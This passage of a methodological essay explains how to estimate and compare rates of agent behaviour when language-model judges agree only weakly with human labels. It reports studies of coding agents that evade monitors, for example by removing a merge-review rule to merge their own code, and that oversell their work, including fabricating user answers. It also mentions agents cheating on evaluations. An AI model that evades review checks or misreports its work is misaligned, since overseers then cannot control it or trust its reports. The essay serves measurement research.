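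With the best weight and many judged transcripts, the variance of the weighted estimate is 1 − phi² times that of an estimate from the human labels alone, as Kim's and Arawjo's formula for the effective sample size implies. At a phi of 0.40, 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels are worth about 119 human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction got 19 labels' worth of information from the same data, and the weighted method adds the 100 labels' worth that the correction discarded.

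The table gives 95% margins for judge C, with 10,000 judged transcripts and 100 randomly chosen human labels.

| Method | Estimate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rate, uncorrected | 40% | ±1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20% | ±16 |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | 20% | ±9 |
| Human labels alone | 20% | ±8 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 20% | ±7 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering of the corrections holds generally in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, no standard method has a lower variance than the best-weighted one. The paper also compares the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using people's votes on a random 10% of the comparisons as the human-labelled subset. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, too wide to be useful,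 and 27 to 30 points wide with the best-weighted method.

But each human subset had only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. So the judges seem not to have narrowed the intervals at all. They were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and researchers can't estimate the best weight precisely from so few labels.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when that uncertainty outweighs the benefit. For data that follow a bell curve, the weighted method improves on using the human labels alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. Estimating the weight and the prevalence from the same labels also tends to make the interval too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the human subset and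 using each half to set the weight for the other, which raises the thresholds to 0.35 and 0.14. The thresholds are only approximate for yes-or-no labels. A judge with a phi of 0.40 should therefore help a little with 100 human labels but may not help with 20.

### A limit on what any correction can save

A better statistical method won't make up for a weak judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method can give a more precise estimate than 1/(1 − phi²) times as many human labels would give alone, however many transcripts the judge labels. The weighted method already reaches this limit. With a phi of 0.40, the limit is 1.19 times as many human labels.

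Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if a judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the system it assesses, phi squared is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels. They had in mind new models that are more capable than their judges. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, a judge more than doubled the value of the labels only when a leading model assessed a much weaker one.

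The limit also applies to many judges of rare behaviour, because the "score" in the proof can measure the absence of a behaviour. Judge B agrees with the human on 89.2% of transcripts, and 90% of the transcripts lack the behaviour, so the condition holds and judge B can at most double the value of the human labels. The same limit applies to any judge that agrees with people at least half the time but less often than a program that always answers "no".

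The proof assumes that people label a random sample and that the method uses only each transcript's two labels, conditions that researchers can sometimes avoid. Stratified sampling may somewhat further reduce the number of human labels needed, though Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely more than doubled the value of those labels. The limit of two also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, as in checking whether an agent deleted a file. But if a judge's kappa is 0.40, its task is evidently not easy for it.

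### When the human subset differs from the full dataset

When the human-labelled subset isn't a random sample, the weighted method no longer looks better in every respect, because the two corrections rely on different assumptions. Rogan–Gladen requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets, while the weighted method requires flagged transcripts to be as likely to contain the behaviour in one set as in the other, and likewise for unflagged transcripts.

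Suppose half of the transcripts in the human-labelled subset have the behaviour, compared with 20% in the full dataset. Judge C's sensitivity and specificity don't change, so Rogan–Gladen still gives 20%. But its precision is 74% in the subset and only 42% in the full dataset. The weighted method applies the subset's precision to the full dataset and gives 41%. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations, where only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased when prevalence in the human-labelled subset differed from that in the full dataset.

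Their simulations don't cover the opposite case, which is probably more common. Suppose people label 150 transcripts that judge C flagged and 150 that it didn't. The judge's precision is the same in this subset as in the full dataset, and the weighted method gives 20%. But flagged transcripts are overrepresented, which makes the judge's sensitivity appear to be 89% and its specificity 62%. With these values, Rogan–Gladen gives 4%.

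| Human subset | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Half with the behaviour, half without | 50% | 20% | 41% |
| Half flagged by the judge, half not | 24% | 4% | 20% |

If researchers recorded how they chose the transcripts, they can weight the labels to match, and all three methods work. The correction matters most when they can't weight the labels, for example when they reuse an old human-labelled subset for new transcripts. Rogan–Gladen is the better choice in that case, but only if the judge labels the new transcripts as accurately as the old ones. A subset of obvious examples, such as the prompted cases in METR's MALT dataset, would overstate the judge's sensitivity and make the corrected rate too low.

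### Real differences that look smaller

Researchers often care less about a rate than about whether it differs between two systems or two prompts. It is tempting to think that a judge's errors cancel out in a comparison. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, they partly do:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Subtracting one system's reported rate from another's cancels the false alarms that occur at any prevalence, but it gives the true difference multiplied by J. Judge A has a J of 0.40. If one system deceives users in 10% of transcripts and another in 30%, judge A reports 34% and 42%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 8, and a rate three times as high looks only about a quarter higher.

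J equals kappa when the judge and the human flag the same share of transcripts, as they do for judges A and B. A kappa of 0.40 then means that the difference measured from the judge's labels is 40% of the true difference. For judge C, which flags too many transcripts, J is 0.55.

A smaller difference is also harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 30%, researchers would need about 60 transcripts per system with perfect labels, but about 570 with judge A. Labelling the extra transcripts costs little, but running an agent to produce them may be expensive.

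If the judge's error rates are the same for every system, its labels still show which system has more of the behaviour. In that case, a clear difference in the labels reflects a real difference that is probably larger, and finding no clear difference is weak evidence that the systems behave alike.

### Differences that the judge creates

Suppose two systems deceive users in exactly 20% of transcripts. Judge C has a sensitivity of 84% for both, but its specificity is 71% for the first system and 81% for the second, perhaps because the second writes in a plainer style. The judge then labels 40% of the first system's transcripts as deceptive and 32% of the second's. This 8-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors, but it is as large as the difference judge A's labels showed when the true difference was 20 points. With 1,000 transcripts per system, it would be highly statistically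 significant.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports such a distortion in a study of how models respond to pressure. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. A follow-up message then either asked the model to reconsider or applied pressure, and an automatic scorer recorded whether the model made an unsupported claim. The scorer had a high overall F1 score of 0.92 on a balanced sample of 288 responses, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% across the six prompts.

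Crayton then had another language model label 300 matched sets of responses. In the scorer's labels, a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral message. In the second model's labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both sets of labels. These results show how much a comparison can depend on the judge, but they don't establish which judge was right, because the reference labels came from a language model rather than people.

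Correcting each condition separately is a remedy, but it needs a lot of human labels. Crayton tried it with 48 reference labels per condition, on a comparison where the scorer gave a difference of 11.3 points. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

Applying one correction to both systems takes less work than correcting each separately, but it can be worse than no correction. In the example above, researchers might measure judge C's error rates on the first system and use them for both. The correction would give the right rate for the first system, 20%, but would give (0.32 + 0.71 − 1) / 0.55, or about 5%, for the second. The spurious difference would grow from 8 points to nearly 15, because the correction divides it by J.

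Fiedler shows this happening with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges marked two small models' answers to exam questions whose correct answers were known. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated advantage of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
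| Judge rates, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate of the difference much worse and still gave an interval well away from zero. Only the weighted method gave the right direction, and it overstated the size of the difference. The judge was far better at marking Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09).

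Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. If the difference is clearly not zero, researchers shouldn't apply the same correction to both systems. But a small human subset can't show that the error rates are equal. With 80 human negatives per system, the margin of error on a difference in specificity is about ±13 points, so researchers could easily miss the 10-point gap that created the spurious difference above. Crayton calculates that detecting a gap of this size would take 292 negatives per condition.

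When a judge's kappa is near 0.40, researchers usually get a better estimate of the difference by having people label a random sample from each group. In the example with judge C, 100 human labels per system would give a margin of ±11 points on the difference, or about ±10 if researchers also used the judge's labels in the weighted method. Neither margin is narrow enough to confirm or rule out a difference of 8 points, but both intervals would centre on the right value.

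The same problem arises when researchers use a label to explain an outcome, for example to ask whether agents that deceive users complete more tasks. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a language model that labelled LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not, but tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs. This made the estimated remote pay gap nearly 40% too small, and adding more adverts could not have fixed this. Checking the jobs labelled remote revealed no problem, because the errors were among the jobs labelled not remote. Farahat corrected the estimate by checking random samples of both groups without seeing the model's labels.

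Errors like these can push an estimate either way. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which three annotators recorded side effects. The drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0 on a log-odds scale. Random errors reduced the estimate to 0.62. Labels from an annotator who missed side effects mainly among treated patients gave 0.37, and labels from one who missed them mainly among untreated patients gave 1.43, although these two annotators had similarly high accuracy.

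### Do rankings of systems survive a low kappa?

Researchers sometimes defend a judge with a low kappa by arguing that it still ranks systems correctly. The best evidence for this comes from search engine research, where people traditionally label how relevant each result is to a query.

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), a language model's relevance labels had a kappa of only 0.26 with human labels, but the same search system ranked first under both. The model's labels were less sensitive, with 65% of pairs of systems differing significantly, compared with 72% under the human labels.

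*LLMJudge* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a larger scale. Teams labelled how relevant passages were to 25 search queries on a four-point scale, and the labels were used to rank systems from an earlier search competition. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) reported the full results for 42 sets of labels. Cohen's kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.06 to 0.29. The rankings were compared with the ranking from human labels using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. Tau ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, so about 91% to 98% of pairs were in the same order as in the human-label ranking.

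One set of labels had a kappa of just 0.03 when the organisers reduced the scale to relevant or not relevant, but its tau was still 0.83. The scores were less reliable than the rankings, because several sets had average relevance labels well above or below the human average and would have misrepresented how good each system was.

This may not apply to agents' transcripts, for two reasons. First, a competition with many strong and weak systems contains many pairs that are easy to order, which raises tau even if the judge can't separate the best systems. Second, these studies label passages rather than systems, so if two search engines return the same passage, a wrong label affects both equally. Each agent produces its own transcripts, so a judge biased against one agent's style will make errors that affect only that agent.

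Later studies of search had more mixed results. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), language models' labels had an alpha of only 0.32 to 0.58 with the human labels but broadly preserved the order of systems. The order was also mostly stable in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), though on a collection where a weighted kappa was 0.52, one system fell from eighth place to eleventh, and some of the top systems changed places on one measure. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found a more serious failure. Its judges placed every search system based on a language model above the "oracle" systems, although the oracle systems ranked higher under the human labels.

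Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the claim on chatbots, where each system writes its own answers. Five judges compared pairs of answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests. Before collecting the results, Han and Kim predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. Only the kappa prediction was correct.

| Judge | Kappa with users' votes | Tau with users' ranking | Pairs of systems in the same order (of 36) |
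|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

The kappas are low partly because each contest had only one user's vote, and votes are noisy. This noise averages out across many contests, which helps explain how a judge with a kappa of 0.30 could order 34 of 36 pairs correctly. A judge's preference for particular systems doesn't average out. Opus and Sonnet placed Claude Opus 4 fourth, while users placed it seventh. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems by about 25 points compared with users. It ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether that was the cause.

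More labels from the same judge didn't solve the problem. In 23 pairs of systems, users clearly preferred one over the other. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to reach the users' conclusion reliably on eight of these pairs and Luna on 16. The users' votes measure preference, not correctness, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong about which answer is better.

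High accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of a set of exam questions correctly, mark the ten best models on the same questions. The resulting ranking was badly wrong. When a better model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks the answer as an error. In the worst case, a judge that is right 90% of the time reliably orders two systems only if their scores differ by more than 20 percentage points.

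Whether a ranking survives depends on how much the judge's bias varies between systems, compared with the true gaps between them. Kappa measures neither. If the bias is the same for every system, even judge A will eventually get the order right, given enough transcripts. But with the unequal specificities in the earlier example, judge C could give a lower rate to a system that deceived users in 30% of transcripts than to one that deceived them in 20%. For the order to come out right reliably, the more deceptive system's true rate would have to be above 32%.

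## When judge counts can serve as exploratory evidence

Whether a judge with a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4 is good enough depends on the claim. One transcript that a person has read and confirmed is enough to show that an agent once deceived a user, but researchers would need much better labels and an experiment to show that deception made agents more successful.

### Exploratory evidence and ground truth

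Labels are exploratory evidence, however accurate they are, when researchers use them to decide what to read or test next and base their conclusions on a separate check. Researchers who treat labels as ground truth calculate their results directly from them.

CAISI's advice on using a judge to detect cheating depends on how often agents cheat. If they rarely cheat, evaluators can use a judge to find suspicious transcripts, read them and discard the attempts in which the agent cheated. If agents cheat often, evaluators can build the judge into the scoring so that it automatically marks those attempts as failures. A false alarm adds a few minutes of reading if a person checks each flag, but it lowers the agent's score if nobody does.

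*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the refusal judge, warns that exploring transcripts is not enough to establish rigorous evidence. Its count of refusals began with a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed clear refusals in other wording. The count could not be used as a refusal rate, but it gave good reason to build a better judge.

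A paper can rely on some judge labels and treat others as exploratory. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests whether agents can explain how parts of a neural network work. Its judges agreed with people at kappas of 0.75 and 0.86 on two measures of the final explanations, but at only 0.48 on whether the agent had a sound plan for validating its explanation. People also agreed less with each other about the plans. The paper relies on judges for those two measures and recommends using the plan label only for qualitative analysis.

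### Six claims and what each requires

| Claim | What must be true of the judge's errors | Check | Is a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs at least once | Nothing | A person confirms a flagged transcript | Yes, and so is a lower one |
| These transcripts deserve reading | Flagged transcripts contain the behaviour more often than unflagged ones | People read a sample of each | Yes |
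| This pattern merits a test | Errors probably don't explain the whole pattern | People read transcripts that fit the pattern and some that don't | Usually |
| The behaviour is commoner in one condition | Sensitivity and specificity are similar in both conditions | People label a sample from each condition | Not without this check |
| The behaviour occurs at this rate | The error rates on these transcripts are known | People label a random sample | No |
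| The behaviour caused the outcome | Errors are unrelated to the outcome | An experiment, with accurate labels in every group | No |

Once a person has confirmed a case, the judge's error rate no longer matters for that case. But the person can also be wrong, so if people agree with each other on the label at a kappa of only 0.40, more than one person should read the transcript.

Following up a false pattern wastes an experiment, which is usually an acceptable risk. Researchers should expect some false patterns, because comparing two conditions on 20 labels at the usual 5% significance level produces about one apparent difference even if none is real. Checking new transcripts will expose patterns that arose by chance, but if the same judge labels them, it will repeat its biases. The judge that counted reported errors as hallucinations in Rodrigues's re-analysis would probably have found the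 same increase in any number of new runs. Testing the pattern properly requires human labels or a measurement that doesn't depend on the judge.

Kappa can't show whether a judge makes errors equally often in the conditions being compared. For example, judges struggled with very long logs in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, so a judge may make more errors in a condition where agents have more time and produce longer transcripts.

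Researchers can calculate how unequal the errors would have to be to produce the whole difference. If the behaviour is equally common in both conditions and the judge has the same sensitivity in both, then:

gap in false-alarm rates needed = observed difference / (1 − prevalence)

If a judge flags a behaviour 8 percentage points more often in one group of transcripts than in another, and the true prevalence is 20% in both, a 10-point gap in false-alarm rates (8/0.80) would be enough to produce the difference. If the human labels can't rule out a gap that large, the difference is still only a hypothesis. A gap in sensitivity alone would have to be 40 points (8/0.20), so false alarms are usually the bigger danger when a behaviour is rare.

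A judge with a phi of 0.40 adds at most about a fifth to the information in a random sample of human labels, so an accurate estimate of how often a behaviour occurs has to come mostly from the human labels.

Causal claims are harder still to support, partly because the judge can often see the outcome. A judge shown that an attempt failed may be more likely to label the agent as having given up, so the label partly reflects the outcome. CAISI gave its judge each attempt's score, which is sensible for finding cheating but makes the labels a poor basis for claims about what causes success. Even perfect labels wouldn't show that giving up causes failure, since agents may give up more often on tasks they would have failed anyway. Researchers could instead give a randomly chosen group of agents an instruction that discourages giving up, and compare their pass rate with that of the other agents.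 This comparison doesn't need a judge if automatic tests determine the pass rates.

### How much reading a judge can save

Judge B flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and 46 of the flagged transcripts contain the behaviour. A random sample of 100 would include about ten transcripts with the behaviour, so a person who reads the flagged ones finds 4.6 times as many cases for the same effort.

When the judge and the human flag equally many transcripts, a simple formula gives the share of flags that are right:

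precision = prevalence + kappa × (1 − prevalence)

| Prevalence | Cases in 100 random transcripts | Cases in 100 flagged, kappa 0.30 | Cases in 100 flagged, kappa 0.40 | Share of all cases missed, kappa 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 65 | 70 | 30% |
| 10% | 10 | 37 | 46 | 54% |
| 1% | 1 | 31 | 41 | 59% |

So a judge with a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4 saves more reading when the behaviour is rare, provided researchers measured the kappa at that prevalence. Judge B's kappa of 0.40 is for a prevalence of 10%. If only 1% of transcripts had the behaviour, about seven of every 100 transcripts the judge flagged would be real cases, which is still seven times as many as in a random sample of 100.

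The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. Judge B leaves 54 of the 100 real cases among its 900 unflagged transcripts, so an unflagged transcript has a 6% chance of containing the behaviour, compared with 10% for any transcript. Suppose people read every flagged transcript in a dataset and confirm none. If the judge misses each case independently, it had a 54% chance of missing a single real case, a 16% chance of missing all of three, and about a 5% chance of missing all of five. But a judge that doesn't recognise one form of deception could miss all 50 examples of it in a dataset, so confirming none of the flags doesn't rule out a large number of real cases.

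Kappa is also a poor guide to which judge to use for a search. At a prevalence of 10%, judge C has a kappa of only 0.26, but people who read the 345 transcripts it flags out of 1,000 will find 84 of the 100 cases. To find as many with judge B, they would have to read the 100 transcripts it flags and about 630 of the rest, chosen at random. When CAISI began looking for cheating, it started with "overzealous" reviewers of this kind, which flagged, for example, any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then removed the false alarms and used what they had read to refine the codebook. Judges that returned message numbers made this faster, because people could go straight to the relevant part of a transcript.

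### How the burden of proof depends on the goal

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose their goal first because it determines how strong the evidence must be. For safety monitoring, a few confirmed incidents may be enough. In their example, a search for coding agents that delete databases, deletions are rare, so people can easily check the flags and the evaluator should concentrate on not missing any. If the goal is to find behaviours associated with success, the judge has to be more accurate, because misses and false alarms can both bias the result. They advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

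They also recommend first checking how common a behaviour is in successful and failed attempts. If nearly all reward hacking occurs in failed attempts, it can't have inflated the pass rate much.

They checked τ-Bench Airline, the customer service test from the first section, to see whether flawed tasks were making agents look worse than they were. They based the codebook on tasks that agents almost never completed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. Of the 25 flawed tasks they found, nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the share that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, on average across 13 agents.

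Checking by hand mattered because the labels decided which tasks counted. If the researchers had trusted GPT-5, whose kappa was 0.44, they would have removed 35 tasks, including 12 of the 25 sound ones. GPT-5 had wrongly excused the agents' failures on those 12 tasks, so removing them would probably have raised the scores further without justification.

The human labels are also open to dispute. A team at Amazon independently checked the same 50 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them, a kappa of 0.64. The two teams agreed that 20 tasks were flawed, so the test clearly had a serious problem, but the 40.0% figure depends partly on whose list one uses.

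Kirgis and colleagues also used a judge to find agents that broke the airline's policy because a user pressed them to. On 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to do this as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their test scores were similar. If the judge had the same error rates on both models, its errors would tend to shrink this ratio rather than create it. But the comparison would be misleading if the judge misread one model's transcripts more often, so it needs human labels for both models.

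### A rule for which labels to use

The August 2026 study *Reading Between The Lines* tests a program that plays witnesses so that lawyers can practise questioning them. A language model judge labels how the witnesses behave, and the study uses PABAK, the version of kappa that adjusts for uneven labels, to decide which labels can support its main claims. A label with a PABAK of at least 0.70 counts as strongly validated, while one between 0.60 and 0.69 needs support from another agreement measure. The study discloses labels below 0.60 but doesn't use them as evidence for its main quantitative claims.

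Because of this rule, the paper dropped the labels for cooperative tone and pushback from its main claims about how witnesses respond to different kinds of question. The judge and the human annotators had agreed on those labels at weighted kappas of only 0.29 and 0.30. The paper used word counts instead, which don't require a judge. Witnesses' answers averaged 176 words for open questions and 68 words for high-pressure ones. In another test, the judge's irritation ratings rose faster than people's, so the paper relied on when irritation first appeared rather than how strong it became.

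The rule's weakness is that it relies on PABAK, which can be high even when a judge never finds the rarer label. The paper's most prominent result is that 297 of 300 cooperative witnesses (99%) refused to accept full personal blame while staying in character. In the human check of this label, annotators failed six of 48 witnesses and the judge passed all 48. PABAK was 0.75, which qualified as strong, but kappa would be 0 because a program that passed every witness would have agreed with the annotators just as often.

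Human annotators therefore passed 87.5% of the witnesses they checked, with a 95% interval from about 75% to 94%. The paper gives an interval of 97.1% to 99.7% for the 99% figure, but this covers only sampling error, not the judge's mistakes. The researchers reread the six transcripts and concluded that the judge had followed the written definition. They may be right, but then the sample contains no agreed failures, so it provides no evidence that the judge can recognise one.

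Judge B would also count as strongly validated under this rule, while judges A and C, which have the same kappa, would not. A rule that also required reasonable agreement on the rarer label would have excluded both judge B and the 99% result.

### Misaligned coding agents in real use

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) is a good test of the six claims because it makes or suggests nearly all of them. Transluce, a research lab, had Claude Opus 5 label about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff's work. The two labels were "overselling", where the agent gives the user a better impression of its work than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion", where the agent weakens a review or check without permission. The judge also marked cases as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious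 consequences.

| | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion | Overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 14.7% | 1.9% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

People mainly helped develop the codebook. They rewrote it after checking severe cases among 100 random sessions, and compared the judge's labels with a small set of their own. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol to generate an argument against each severe label, and reviewed the cases where its conclusion differed from the judge's. This was a sensible way to reduce false alarms among severe cases, but Transluce reports no kappa, sensitivity or specificity for any of the labels.

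The study establishes that both behaviours occur, and its examples would be just as convincing if the judge's kappa were 0.10. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent recorded a specific user decision for each one, and the user later asked where the answers had come from. In another session, an agent removed the rule requiring review before a merge, merged its own code and then restored the rule.

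The labels are also useful for choosing transcripts to read and for forming hypotheses. Transluce read severe cases of monitor evasion and suggested that overeagerness was often the cause, because agents reasoned that skipping a check was "pragmatic" for a small change. In many of these cases, instructions also told the agent to coordinate other agents rather than write code itself. Researchers could test both possible causes by giving agents the same tasks under different instructions.

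Transluce warns against comparing models because people used them for different tasks. Overselling rates range from 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but each rate comes from fewer than 50 sessions.

Overselling was probably more common in the SWE-chat sessions, where the judge flagged 34.7%, than in Transluce's own, where it flagged 5.7%. If the true rate were 5.7% in both, the judge would have had to wrongly flag about 31% of the honest SWE-chat sessions and none of Transluce's, which seems unlikely. The study can't show whether the difference was due to the users, the tasks or the agents. The difference in severe monitor evasion is less certain, because a false-alarm rate of only 1.9% in SWE-chat would erase it.

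The same problem affects the severe rates. If the judge wrongly called 1% of SWE-chat sessions severe, about half of its severe cases of monitor evasion would be false alarms. SWE-chat had only about 180 severe labels, so people could have read them all and reported how many they confirmed. Missed cases are harder to count. Transluce found that judges had trouble noticing what an agent had left out, such as a review it never requested, because this meant checking the whole transcript. Transluce also counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, so the severe rates probably understate how common serious misconduct is.

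The rates may not apply to other users either. One person's sessions accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, perhaps because that person had set explicit rules for code review. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. Many other sessions had no review to evade, so a rate calculated only from sessions with a review would be more informative. Session length also affects the rate, because the judge labels each session by its worst moment and a longer session has more chances to include a severe one.

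### What a paper should report

A paper helps readers most by publishing the full table of judge labels against human labels. From it, they can calculate kappa, sensitivity, specificity and how often each rater applied a label, and see the direction of the judge's errors. In Ma and colleagues' tables for their tool-using agents, people passed 44 of 100 attempts. The judge passed 34, including only two of the 56 that people had failed, so its success rates are probably too low.

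Studies that report a judge's agreement with human annotators should also report how well the annotators agree with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give up their position when users attack it, reports kappas of 0.41 to 0.47 between the judge and its annotators and 0.395 between the annotators themselves. A reader who saw only the judge's kappas might attribute all the disagreement to the judge's errors. The paper concludes that ambiguous cases are the main source of error, but only 30 responses were labelled by two people, which is too few to show that the judge is as accurate as the annotators.

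Every kappa and rate needs a confidence interval, and the paper should state which sources of error the interval covers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* lists several possible sources, including the choice of transcripts, the choice of human-labelled cases and differences between repeated runs of the judge.

If a paper compares conditions, it should give a separate error table for each and state how unequal the errors would have to be to erase the difference. If it reports a rate, it should print the judge's raw rate next to the corrected one and name the correction method. Under Rodrigues's plan for a human check, if kappa is below 0.60, the annotator's rates will appear beside the judges' so readers can see how far apart they are.

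Papers should also report how many flagged transcripts people read, how they chose them and how many they confirmed. A few striking examples show that a behaviour occurs, but estimating how often the judge's flags are right takes a random sample of them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends reporting how many cases people reviewed and how often they overturned the model's label, along with the exact model version and the date of the run.

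Where possible, researchers should repeat the main analysis without the judge. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) did this for errors in AI-written references. Its judge was harsher than the human annotator, with a kappa of about 0.67 calculated from the published counts. Most of the disagreement was over two kinds of field, and kappa rose to 0.84 when those fields were excluded. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones in the checked sample changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Simple text matching had settled 94.1% of fields without a judge, and the models ranked in the same order on those fields alone. These checks are more reassuring than a high kappa because they show that the judge's errors hardly affect the conclusions.

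### Do weak numbers become findings?

Readers tend to repeat a percentage and forget the caveats, so calling it exploratory may not stop them from remembering it as a finding. Researchers can do this too. Transluce's conclusion gives the 1.9% rate for severe monitor evasion as if it applied to all 8,600 sessions, although it comes from SWE-chat alone. With Transluce's own sessions included, the rate would be about 1.1%.

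Withholding the results would also hide the confirmed cases, which other researchers may need to know about. Researchers can report numbers that are hard to misread and mark each exploratory claim where it appears. For example, "People read 50 flagged transcripts and confirmed 23" is true even if the judge is poor, and it is hard to mistake for a prevalence estimate. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which tests whether a judge can predict which version of a web page will do better in a trial, marks one of its results this way. Nearly half of the published winners it used as ground truth came from trials without a significant difference, and the judge agreed with those more than with the reliable ones. The paper labels this analysis exploratory but points out that it weakens the case for the judge's skill rather than adding a new claim. Exploratory evidence is often enough for that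 purpose, because withdrawing a claim can take less evidence than establishing one.

Calling judge results exploratory is an adequate defence when a paper reports confirmed cases or hypotheses, but not when it reports rates. If a paper prints an uncorrected judge rate in its abstract, calling the work exploratory in the method section will do little to stop people quoting that rate.

### Do strict thresholds waste useful labels?

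A strict threshold has the opposite problem of excluding useful judges. Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 would exclude judge B, even though its flags contain 4.6 times as many real cases as a random sample. A strict threshold may also exclude the most important behaviours, since deception is harder to label than refusal. Kirgis and colleagues address a similar worry, that using judges to check agents only moves the problem to the judges. They argue that an imperfect judge can still provide valuable evidence at a reasonable cost, and that checking a transcript for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task.

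Defenders of thresholds can reply that, without one, researchers will find a use for whatever kappa they get and will call failed labels "exploratory". A threshold fixed in advance prevents this, and readers can easily check it.

Both sides are right if researchers set the threshold for each claim rather than for the label as a whole. A label that is too weak to support a published rate can still guide a search, but researchers should set a standard for that use too. For example, they could have people read 50 flagged transcripts and 50 random ones without knowing which are which, and decide in advance to keep the judge only if the flagged set contains at least three times as many real cases. Judge B would probably pass, with about 23 real cases expected in the flagged set and five in the random set.
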